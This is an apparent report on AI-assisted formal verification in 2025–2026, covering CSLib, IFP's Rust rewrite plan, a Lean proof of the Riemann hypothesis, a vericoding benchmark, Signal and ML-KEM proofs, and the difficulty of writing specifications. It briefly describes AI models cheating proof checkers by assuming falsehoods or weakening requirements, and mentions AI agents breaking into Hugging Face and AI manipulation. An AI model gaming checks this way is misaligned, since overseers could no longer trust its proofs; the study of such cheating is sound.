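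Atlas Computing's job advertisement *Incubated Founder* describes a role in which a founder is meant to spend between six months and two years turning a rough idea into a plan that experts consider plausible and funders want to support. The founder then leaves to run a new organisation with an initial grant of around $10 million. The first group is to work on the security of AI infrastructure, for example by preventing the theft of a model's weights. If a founder started in January 2027 and took the full two years, the plan would be funded in January 2029, and the new organisation would begin its work after that.

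### A shared library of computer science

Rademaker, a researcher at Atlas, is also technical lead of CSLib, which aims to do for computer science what Mathlib has done for mathematics. Mathlib is a large shared library of definitions and proofs in Lean that mathematicians build on and AI developers use to train provers. Lean has far fewer definitions and proofs for computer science, so someone who wants to verify a program may first have to define basic concepts.

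Atlas shares the CSLib project with others. CSLib's steering committee consists of researchers from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the organisation that develops Lean, and several universities. The committee announced the official launch in February 2026. Its members, with Rademaker and another colleague, set out their plans in a white paper, *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026).

Part of the plan is to formalize standard algorithms, with proofs that they work and limits on how long they take. One example is merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and merges the results. CSLib's version counts comparisons as it runs, and a theorem limits them to *n* × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ for a list of *n* items, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so sorting 1,000 items takes at most 10,000 comparisons. But programmers have to mark by hand each step to be counted. If they forget one, Lean can accept a valid proof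 of a limit that is too low, because the proof covers only the marked steps.

The other part deals with everyday code. Barrett and colleagues want tools to translate languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole, a new language inside Lean that reads like pseudocode. The programmer states what the code must do and gives an invariant for each loop. Software then turns the task into small statements, called *verification conditions*, for a person or an AI to prove in Lean. For a loop, one condition is that the invariant holds at the start and another is that each pass preserves it, which are the same two parts as in the tank proof.

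In February 2026, a prototype could generate these conditions from Boole programs, but translating mainstream code at scale was still a plan. In the medium term, Barrett and colleagues want to cover every algorithm and data structure that a typical computer science graduate meets, but they give no date. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists 18 that depend on CSLib. One is a Lean version of Amazon's library for arithmetic on large numbers, part of a project that Rademaker started.

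CSLib is the kind of preparation Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended. People can write its definitions without waiting for better AI, and any improvement in AI provers makes the library quicker to build and more useful.

### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a focused research organisation that would use AI to rewrite important open-source software in Rust. The organisation would aim to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, at a cost of roughly $100 million over five years. IFP wants the US government to provide $50–75 million of this and suggests that companies could contribute 30–40% of the total. The schedule is tight, since five years from publication in August 2025 would end in August 2030.

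IFP asks for safer code, but not for proof that the code meets a full specification. Much old software is written in C or C++, which let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. IFP estimates that such errors cause about 70% of the security flaws in this code. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks its strict rules about memory. It does much the same job as a proof checker, but only for memory safety.

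The organisation would use automated tests and expert review to make sure that a new library does the same job as the old one. IFP mentions formal verification only as something the Rust code would make easier later.

This explains the price of about $1 a line. The seL4 kernel cost $362 a line including its proof, and at that rate 100 million lines would cost $36 billion. The cheaper guarantee does not rule out other kinds of error. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), new Rust versions of basic tools in the Ubuntu operating system led to 44 security advisories, none for memory errors.

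IFP expects to save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average. The average cost per flaw is then $27,000, so saving $2 billion requires removing about 74,000 flaws, or one for every 1,350 lines of code.

IFP thought in 2025 that AI could already translate code well enough for human review to take longer than translation. A rewrite in May 2026 supports this. AI agents rewrote Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript programs, from the Zig language into Rust. Bun has about 535,000 lines, and its lead developer reported that the job took 11 days and $165,000 in AI fees. That is about 49,000 lines a day at 31 cents each. IFP's plan needed about 62,000 lines a day from the date of publication. At Bun's price, the AI fees for 100 million lines would be $31 million, less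 than a third of the plan's budget.

But Bun's developers took much longer to release the new version than the AI had taken to write it. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that as of 27 July they had released nothing for 11 weeks. The backlog of proposed changes from Bun's automated account had also grown, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. By the end of October, Botmonster Tech counted Bun among the projects that had replaced working code with Rust.

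Google had a similar experience on a smaller scale when it used AI to translate giflib, a C library for handling GIF images, to Rust. The team compared the two versions by running both on many automatically generated inputs. The Rust version was as fast, but the work still required human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

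IFP acknowledges that operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software because they worry about compatibility or about disrupting a working system. It would therefore track how many people adopt the new libraries. But its only dated target is for lines of code, so the project could meet that target while many organisations kept running the old versions.

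## AI-written proofs and verified code, 2025 and 2026

IFP's plan to rewrite code doesn't require proof of what the new code does, but the other plans depend on AI being able to write such proofs. By November 2026, AI could write proofs in research mathematics and for some of the world's most widely used encryption code. But that code is short and well documented, unlike most of the software the plans would replace.

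### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from a standard estimate. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean. By comparison, the proof of the seL4 kernel has about 200,000 lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper with the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

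Volunteers needed one day to confirm that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow a list that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

- The statement is the right one. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
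- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it, and they all got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Somebody could hide an altered definition among 17 million lines, so volunteers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

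The checkers worked on a file containing only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original library could not have interfered with them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Alpöge and Claude took months to find the proof. The program nanoda checked it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Claude had written con-leche, according to another, 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Programs by other people also verified the proof. Without them, it would be worrying that an AI that helped find the proof had also written its checker.

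Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on this difference between finding a proof and checking one. Mathematicians can be confident in the theorem without trusting Claude, even though nobody has read the whole proof. Proofs in ordinary prose don't have this protection. On the day Alpöge released his library, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

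Size could still be an obstacle for machines that must check a proof before they act. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, and compiling the library needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. A data centre can manage that, but a drone or a door lock cannot. Such a device would need a much shorter proof, or it would have to accept a signed message from a bigger computer that had checked the proof. In the second case, its safety would also depend on that computer.

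### PhD-level proving within two years

The July 2024 forecast of PhD-level theorem proving within about two years was right, give or take a few months.

At the time, the best systems solved about half of the competition problems in miniF2F. In August 2025 Seed-Prover, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, solved 99.6% of them, along with more than half of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. It also solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, using a companion program for geometry.

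The following year AI moved on to research problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score had been about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a high score shows that an AI can solve hard problems but not that it can write a proof a machine can check.

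OpenAI published 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. They are better evidence of what AI can do alone than the Riemann proof, which Alpöge guided heavily. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started in a simpler setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But hardly anyone with a PhD could have proved the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance, so by November AI had gone well beyond the forecast.

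Dalrymple and colleagues had also expected an expert-level prover "in the coming years", and it took about two and a half.

Mathematics is easier than software for this purpose in two ways. First, Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts trusted, whereas most programs have no formal specification. Second, programmers keep changing their code, which then has to be verified again. Mathematicians will spend years working out why Alpöge's proof is true, but they won't have to prove the hypothesis again.

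### What a vericoding task asks for

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest test of AI on verified programming. It contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Vericoding means having an AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. Tegmark is a co-author, and he and most of the others work with the Beneficial AI Foundation or at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

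One task is to write a program that adds binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [1, 0, 1] stands for 5. Given any two such lists, the program must return a list of 0s and 1s that stands for their sum. For 3 and 5, it could return [0, 0, 0, 1], which stands for 8.

The program is easy to write. It goes through the digits in order and carries a 1 whenever a column adds up to 2 or more. The proof needs an invariant, which is that after *i* columns, the number written so far plus the carry times 2ⁱ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the first *i* digits of each input. When no digits are left, the program writes down the final carry, and the invariant then gives the result the specification requires. Bursuc and colleagues found that AI models rarely had trouble writing programs like this but often failed to find the invariants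 and other steps needed for the proof.

Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for tasks in the hardest set, and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. A separate script looked for cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or replacing the requirement with one that is always true.

| Language | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
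|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are therefore the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best model alone solved between two thirds and four fifths as many.

### Why Dafny was easier than Lean

Much of the difference comes from how much of the proof each language automates. In Dafny and Verus, the AI adds invariants and other hints to the program, and a conventional solver fills in the routine reasoning. In Lean, the AI has to write much more of the proof itself. A person working in Lean sees after every step what remains to be proved, but the models in this test were shown this only after each complete attempt.

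Verus is harder than Dafny because it deals with numbers as a computer stores them. Dafny's integers can be as large as necessary, but a Rust program might store a number as a signed eight-bit integer, which can't exceed 127. Adding 100 to 100 would then overflow, and the proof has to show that this never happens. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models' training data contained fewer examples of it.

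Bursuc and colleagues think models scored low in Lean mostly because developers had trained them to use it for proving mathematical theorems rather than facts about programs. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued in 2023 that splitting a proof into parts should work better for programs than for mathematics. In September 2025, however, models did better at mathematics, with near-perfect scores on competition problems in Lean and 27% on small programs. If training was the cause, developers could fix it, and the work on Signal a year later suggests that they did.

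The paper also reports an easier test, in which the AI receives a finished Dafny program and only has to prove it correct. Tegmark quoted figures of 68% and 96% from this test in a talk, but the 68% is for a single model, Claude 3 Opus in June 2024, and the 96% is for several models together. Claude Opus 4.1 alone reached 89%. That gain of 21 percentage points is still large, and it cuts the failure rate to about a third, from 32% to 11%.

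Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often as their solutions grew longer. They also did badly on arithmetic with very large numbers, which much encryption depends on. Nine models together solved only 48% of those tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. In about a quarter of the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, the specification was too weak or a poor translation of the original.

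### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

The messaging app Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. Its encryption is an attractive target for verification because WhatsApp and other apps use the same protocol. By October 2025, the company Cryspen had proved properties of the core of one new component. Cryspen wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away".

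In April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean launched Signal Shot, an open project to verify the protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls it a challenge to the community. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented three stages, without dates:

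1. Prove that the protocols are secure as abstract designs and, separately, that individual functions in the code do what they should.
2. Connect the two, so that the security of the design carries over to the code.
3. Verify how the app manages its conversations, and that the protocols remain secure in combination.

Tegmark's rule was that people write the specifications and AI agents may write the proofs. People also review the proofs after Lean has checked them, to make sure others can read and maintain them. The job is big, since one library that Signal depends on has 607 functions, according to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying*. In April the team was still asking volunteers to fill in missing specifications and proofs.

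On 10 November 2026, less than seven months after the launch, Google DeepMind announced that it had proved the main security properties of Signal's one-to-one chats. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs cover how two phones agree on a secret key and how they keep changing it as they exchange messages. They show, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and that the conversation becomes secure again after the phones have changed their keys.

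DeepMind's proof applies to the compiled program, the instructions a processor carries out, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The proof required a formal description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the processor design in most phones. That description and the specifications total about 26,000 lines, which people have to trust because no proof covers them. Later projects can reuse the processor description.

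The work took four weeks. AI models helped the researchers turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs without human help, and Lean's kernel checked the results against the approved specifications. Finally, the agents flagged about 1% of the total for human review, according to a DeepMind announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

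The experts had to review one per cent of the 6.5 million lines, or 65,000 lines of Lean. A reader of Schneier's blog estimated that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines, which makes the review equivalent to six or seven books.

The agents found no new flaws in Signal, but they recognised known flaws in older versions and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This was an important test, because the older versions would also have met a specification that was too weak.

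DeepMind verified a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one chats rather than the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation or side channels, such as clues that an attacker can pick up from how long a calculation takes, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) also lists Signal's servers as excluded. Even if the encryption is proven correct, an attacker who takes over somebody's phone can read the messages on the screen.

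Signal Shot is still useful after DeepMind's result because the two projects verify different versions of the code, and Signal Shot aims to produce proofs that programmers can maintain. When Signal releases an update, someone has to prove the changed parts again. If AI can do that in a few hours, it may not matter that nobody can read the old proof.

### The same algorithm at Apple and Microsoft

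Apple and Microsoft have each proved that their own code for ML-KEM matches the same US government standard. ML-KEM is an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key, and it should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Microsoft says AI agents played a large part in its work, while Apple's account doesn't mention AI.

Apple added encryption of this kind to its corecrypto library in 2024 and published the proofs in May 2026. The proofs also cover ML-DSA, a digital signature algorithm. Apple's engineers translated the C code into a formal language by hand, and a tool confirmed that the translation was accurate. They also translated the standard by hand and proved in Isabelle that the two translations agree, which took more than 50,000 proof steps. Apple had written some routines directly in processor instructions for speed, and the team proved each one equivalent to the C routine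 it replaces.

Apple says formal verification requires "a tremendous investment of time and deep expertise". The investment made sense for corecrypto because more than 2.5 billion active devices use it. Through the proofs, Apple found that an early version of ML-DSA was missing a step. In rare cases, the omission would have let numbers go outside the expected range and produced wrong results. Apple thinks ordinary testing would not have caught it. The team also found an error in someone else's published proof. Apple's own proof assumes the compiler works correctly, and it does not cover every message length for ML-DSA.

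Microsoft began with ML-KEM and SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the Rust code in current test versions of Windows. Engineers write the Rust as usual, and Aeneas translates it into Lean. AI agents help draft the specification from the published standard and write many of the proofs.

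People review the specification, which follows the standard almost line by line to make the comparison easy. It is also a program, so they can run it on official examples with known answers. Microsoft does not say how many hours this takes, but it reports that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months.

The agents also repair proofs after programmers reorganise the code. This could matter more than the initial saving, because few companies would accept delays like the seL4 team's every time they improved a product.

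Comparing the two projects does not isolate the value of AI, because Rust's memory rules remove some of the hardest reasoning that C requires. Microsoft would have had an easier job even without agents. But Apple's project shows what a well-funded team of specialists can do for a few algorithms in about two years, and Microsoft is already extending its method to at least three more algorithms.

### From 1,200 lines to 100 million

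These projects all involve cryptography, which is unusually well suited to verification. The programs are short, a public standard often specifies exactly what they should do, and so many people depend on them that a high cost per line is justified.

HighVoltage targets about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux operating system that set up connections for WireGuard, a program that encrypts internet traffic for companies and industrial control systems. Two teams are attempting the same job with different tools. The software company Galois uses Rocq and an established set of tools for C, while the AI company Math, Inc. uses Lean and newer tools, which it will help improve. RAND, an American research institute, conceived and funds the project.

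At seL4's average rate, verifying 1,200 lines would take one specialist about a year and a half. Galois' *High Voltage* sets a goal of days or weeks. If the attempt fails, the teams will document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short. *High Voltage* describes the plan and reports no results.

| Project | Size | Time | People's part | AI's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighVoltage | About 1,200 lines of C | Aim of days or weeks | Run two competing methods | Write most of the proof | None announced in the plan |
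| Signal Shot | Signal's protocol and Rust code | Since April 2026 | Write specifications, review proofs | Write proofs | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| DeepMind's Signal proof | 6.5 million lines of proof | Four weeks | Review specifications and 1% of the proof | Draft specifications, write all proofs | Proved for one-to-one chats |
| Apple | Two algorithms, over 50,000 proof steps | 2024 to May 2026 | Translations and proofs | None mentioned | Proved, with one bug fixed before release |
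| Microsoft | Two algorithms | First proofs released | Review specifications, guide agents | Draft specifications, write proofs | Proved, in test versions of Windows |

Goldhaber and Omohundro also thought that by about July 2026 AI might write verified control software in an afternoon. This is probably true for the water tank's controller, which fits in a few lines, because the models of 2025 could already handle most Dafny tasks of that size. The prediction looks premature for a real factory. DeepMind needed four weeks and a team of experts in November 2026 for a part of Signal whose design cryptographers had studied for years, and a factory controller also needs a model of the factory.

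The software that the plans would replace is far larger. Galois writes that critical infrastructure relies on "millions of lines of legacy C code", and IFP's target is 100 million lines before 2030, equal to about 83,000 projects the size of HighVoltage. If AI wrote all the proofs and one expert took a week to specify and review each project, finishing between January 2027 and the end of 2029 would require about 530 experts working every week. Training that many people is possible, but Miyazono already saw a shortage in 2024.

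The estimate is also too low, because a proof of the whole would require showing that the parts work together, in addition to the 83,000 separate proofs. Apple's engineers point out that two routines can each be correct and still fail together if the first produces a number outside the range the second accepts. Heiser's finding that proof effort grows with the square of a specification's size is based on proofs written by hand, and it is too early to know how much AI changes it.

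This delays a plan less if verifying only some of the code is already useful. Atlas Computing and the supporters of guaranteed safe AI can use the new provers now, starting with the most important code. But Tegmark and Omohundro's chip is of little use until someone has proved everything its owner needs to run, including the operating system, so verifying the easiest programs first would not make it useful any sooner.

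## Writing and checking specifications, 2024 to 2026

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. AI agents wrote the proofs for Signal's encryption, but human experts still had to review every specification. If choosing and checking specifications can't be made much faster, better provers will do little to bring forward the later steps of the roadmaps.

### Decades to define "secure"

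In August 2024, Wei Dai, who wrote the encryption library Crypto++, commented on *Provably Safe AI*. He asked Omohundro why he was so optimistic, given that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler properties than the ones he wanted. Dai had raised related doubts in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Dai, 2012). He feared that someone would prove an AI design safe, and that the proof or its definition of "safe" would then turn out to be wrong.

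Cryptographers have made both mistakes, as *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as finding the factors of a large number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

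A small example shows why that matters. Rabin's system encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Let *n* be 77, whose factors, 7 and 11, the attacker doesn't know. The attacker squares 10, which leaves a remainder of 23, and gets the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user's program returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker now has the secret factors.

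Rabin correctly proved that anyone who can decrypt can also factor, which is why the attack works. But his definition of security left out attackers who can get the user to decrypt for them. In 1998, 19 years later, Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts.

Another of MIRI's examples is a 2007 signature scheme with an error in its four-page security proof. A proof checker would have caught that error, but it can't detect that a definition omits a kind of attacker. AI may help find such omissions, because much of the delay in cryptography came from waiting for someone to think of the attack, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at finding attacks.

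Omohundro had already come closest to answering Dai's question in his reply to an earlier comment. He wanted to start with rules for things like voting, banking and communication, and to prove that they withstand particular classes of attack. Dai objected that a correctly implemented voting system would not stop an AI from creating a bioweapon, so the plan was no alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro replied that the low ambition was "just for this initial stage", because nobody can fully trust a formal agreement until the hardware and software that carry it out are proven.

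This is a sensible order of work, and the Signal proof shows that modest properties can be worth proving. But the plan postpones the difficult definitions and gives no reason to think they will take less time than cryptography's did. If they also take two decades, counting from 2024, they will be finished in 2044, after even Erdil's median date for full automation.

### A formula that nobody checked

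People can also make mistakes when they formalize a definition that everyone accepts. In February 2026, cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published a study describing six vulnerabilities, five of them new, in three cryptographic libraries from the developer CE Labs. In one library, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program would reuse a number that it must never use twice.

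CE Labs answered a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, then examined that code, and its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three more errors. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, the algorithm that Apple and Microsoft also verified, and one was in a proof.

The first was a rounding mistake. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to save space and later scales them up again. To scale up a four-bit number, the published standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. One way to round is to add half the divisor, here 8, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, the right amount for the compression formula just above it, which divides by 3,329. It turned 1 into 312 instead of 208, and 0 into 104 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes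 that the formula gives a different result from the standard on every input, which is slightly exaggerated, since for 11-bit numbers both turn 0 into 0.

The other error in the specification was a missing conversion step in encryption. The faulty proof relied on a statement that all 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit.

The program used the right formulas, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the developers had told their proof assistant to *admit* this proof, or accept it without checking. The standard build settings also skipped slow proofs, and the project's documentation listed the work as complete.

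Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown that the program met an incorrect specification. But this program's code was correct, and nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect formula. The argument would apply to code that an AI had written from the specification, because vericoding could have produced a program with the wrong formula and a valid proof that it met the specification.

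The company says CE Labs blocked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, rejected its fixes and accused it of bad faith. Four days later, CE Labs' chief executive added the same fixes under his own name. CE Labs publicly responded to only two of the six vulnerabilities and said one of them was in unverified code around a verified core. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but anyone can check the rounding error with a calculator.

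The case is weak evidence against formal verification, because nobody had run the checks that would have caught these errors. Developers can prevent a repeat without any new AI by having a simple program list every admitted proof and publishing the list with the code.

### The $292 million message

On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 tokens, worth $292 million, from the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO in one transaction. A program on the Ethereum blockchain held the tokens and released them when it received an approved message from another blockchain. Someone had compromised the single outside service that approved these messages, and it signed a forged one. Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* reports that every audited component on the blockchain did what its designers had specified.

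Runtime Verification sells formal verification, but it describes these components as audited rather than proven, so the theft was not a case of a proof failing. But a proof that the program releases tokens only for correctly signed messages would not have prevented it, because the forged message was correctly signed.

The owners wanted tokens to leave only if someone was entitled to them. Nobody can prove that about the Ethereum program alone, because it cannot directly read the other blockchain. A proof would also have to assume that the outside service signs only true messages. An engineer who had to write down that assumption might have noticed that $292 million depended on one service, and could have required several independent services to sign. AI could help find such assumptions, but the owners would still have to decide how much extra security to pay for.

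### Which specifications AI can write

Large proofs need many specifications, and most of them are internal. For the water tank, the 100-litre limit is the top-level requirement and the 95-litre limit is internal. A wrong guess by an AI about the internal limit would do no harm, because the proof would fail and the AI would have to try again.

AI already writes internal specifications well. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which wrote all the internal specifications and proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in AI fees, without changing the code that runs. But people had to supply the top-level specifications and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and the verification doesn't cover the versions of the code that use special processor instructions for speed.

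The top-level specification can't be checked for mistakes in the same way, because there is no higher-level statement to compare it with. AI can still help people write it. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers about examples. If a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, TiCoder might ask whether [3, 2, 1] is an acceptable output for [1, 3, 2]. The reply shows whether the programmer wants the smallest or largest number first, and the programmer doesn't need to read any logic.

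The same method would work for the two translations of "the tank must never overflow". A tool could show a user a case where the level is 99 litres at one check, 101 litres two seconds later and 99 litres at the next check, and the user could say whether that is acceptable. Only the careless translation allows it. Once somebody has written both versions formally, finding a case where they differ is a search problem, which suits AI and conventional solvers.

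Brun and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could often turn a programmer's short description of a function into a formal statement about its result, and that these statements exposed real bugs. They think AI could produce specifications, code and proofs together within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), though they expect the first specifications to be partial. Progress on proofs has been faster than they expected, at least for cryptography.

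Larger designs gave AI more trouble. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, records the talks at an expert seminar in September 2025. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed had given people and teams of AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. In the preliminary results, the agents wrote specifications that looked correct but settled details too early, lost track of the context and let one misunderstanding lead to others. Castillo-Effen called these specifications "specifictions". People did better because they knew things that the requirements left out and kept reformulating the problem before formalizing it. Today's agents are much stronger than those of 2025, but they can't recover a requirement that nobody has given them.

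### Knowing that a translation is right

Few figures show how often AI translates a requirement correctly. Brun and colleagues cite improvements of 30 to 50% in code accuracy or bug detection in many cases, but these figures measure whether the drafts are useful, not whether they match what people meant. Brun and colleagues call for benchmarks and user studies because researchers have tested many of the tools only on small examples. The closest figure still comes from the vericoding benchmark, where about a quarter of the successful solutions inspected had a faulty specification.

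People have several ways to look for such mistakes:

- They can run the specification on examples with known answers, as Microsoft does. Trying 0 would have exposed the rounding error in ML-KEM.
- They can make sure that a program with a known flaw fails the specification, as DeepMind did with old versions of Signal.
- They can prove consequences that ought to follow. A specification for a bank transfer should imply that the total amount of money stays the same.
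- They can have two AI models write the specification separately and then look for a case where the drafts differ.

The last method depends on the models making different mistakes. If each model gets a quarter of its drafts wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 6% of tasks. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 25%, and comparing the drafts won't reveal the errors. For this reason, a working group at the seminar recommended using different models and warned against having one model write both the code and its specification.

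None of these checks can prove that a specification is right, because what people want is not a formal statement. Checking can also take up much of the work. Pamela Zave of Princeton University told the seminar that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks is there only for validation.

AI can write many of those extra lines, but somebody has to understand the results. Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho tested hints for students learning to write specifications, including pictures of cases that their specifications got wrong. Only showing students exactly where the error was helped at the time, and none of the hints improved what they remembered later. Shahar Maoz of Tel Aviv University found in an experiment with 181 people that formulas with fewer negations and operators were easier to understand. An AI could simplify a specification this way and prove that the new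 version means the same as the old one.

This would make an expert's review faster without replacing the expert. Chechik and colleagues report that another working group considered it a bad idea for non-experts to model a subject with AI, since they can't tell whether its answers are right. The group thought experts should use AI to get started and to look for cases they had missed. Atlas Computing's planned tool for drafting and validating specifications faces the same difficulty, because its users still need to know what they want.

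### Harm to people

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to meet "human-specified requirements", the most important of which is not harming people. Omohundro told Dai that in one stable future, people would be free to do anything that doesn't harm other people or the proven infrastructure. That infrastructure would need a formal definition of harm.

Some tasks need only a small part of such a definition. Dalrymple suggests that people could probably write a specification for robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. The robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks the most likely failure is a specification so strict that the AI does nothing.

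"Never injure anyone" would have that effect, because a panel can always fall off a roof. The specification would instead need a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of injury per roof. If the robots fitted panels on a million roofs a year, this would allow an average of one injury a year. A limit ten times as strict would allow one every ten years, but the work might be slower and cost more. With a good model of the robots and their surroundings, AI could calculate any added time and expense and prove that a plan meets either limit. People would still have to agree on which limit to accept and who gets to choose.

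Dalrymple's script does not address manipulation, which is a harder problem. In his 2012 essay, Dai imagined living in an impregnable fortress until an AI persuades him to give up his goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. Nobody has broken in, but it is hard to say that his property is secure. A specification that ruled this out would have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which requires some account of what the owner really wants. The framework's highest specification level would have to include such an account.

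The table separates the AI abilities that each kind of specification still lacks from the agreement it still lacks.

| Specification | AI ability still missing | Human agreement still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption program matches a public standard | Little | None, because the standard settles it |
| New software does what the old software's users need | Inferring what undocumented code was for | Which of the old program's quirks to keep |
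| A DNA synthesiser refuses dangerous sequences | Judging sequences that nobody has studied | What goes on the list, and which researchers are exempt |
| A robot rarely injures anyone | Reliable models of people and their surroundings | How much risk is acceptable |
| An AI never manipulates anyone | Recognising manipulation reliably | What counts as manipulation |

In a forum comment about values in general, Dai writes that settling them seems to require a method of deliberation so convincing that everyone agrees with it. If safety specifications had to wait for that, no short schedule could be met. But societies make laws without agreeing on values, and Omohundro proposed choosing the rules by existing methods such as voting. Voting would give people a way to reach a decision, although, as Dai pointed out, proving that the votes were counted correctly would not show that the chosen rules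 are safe.

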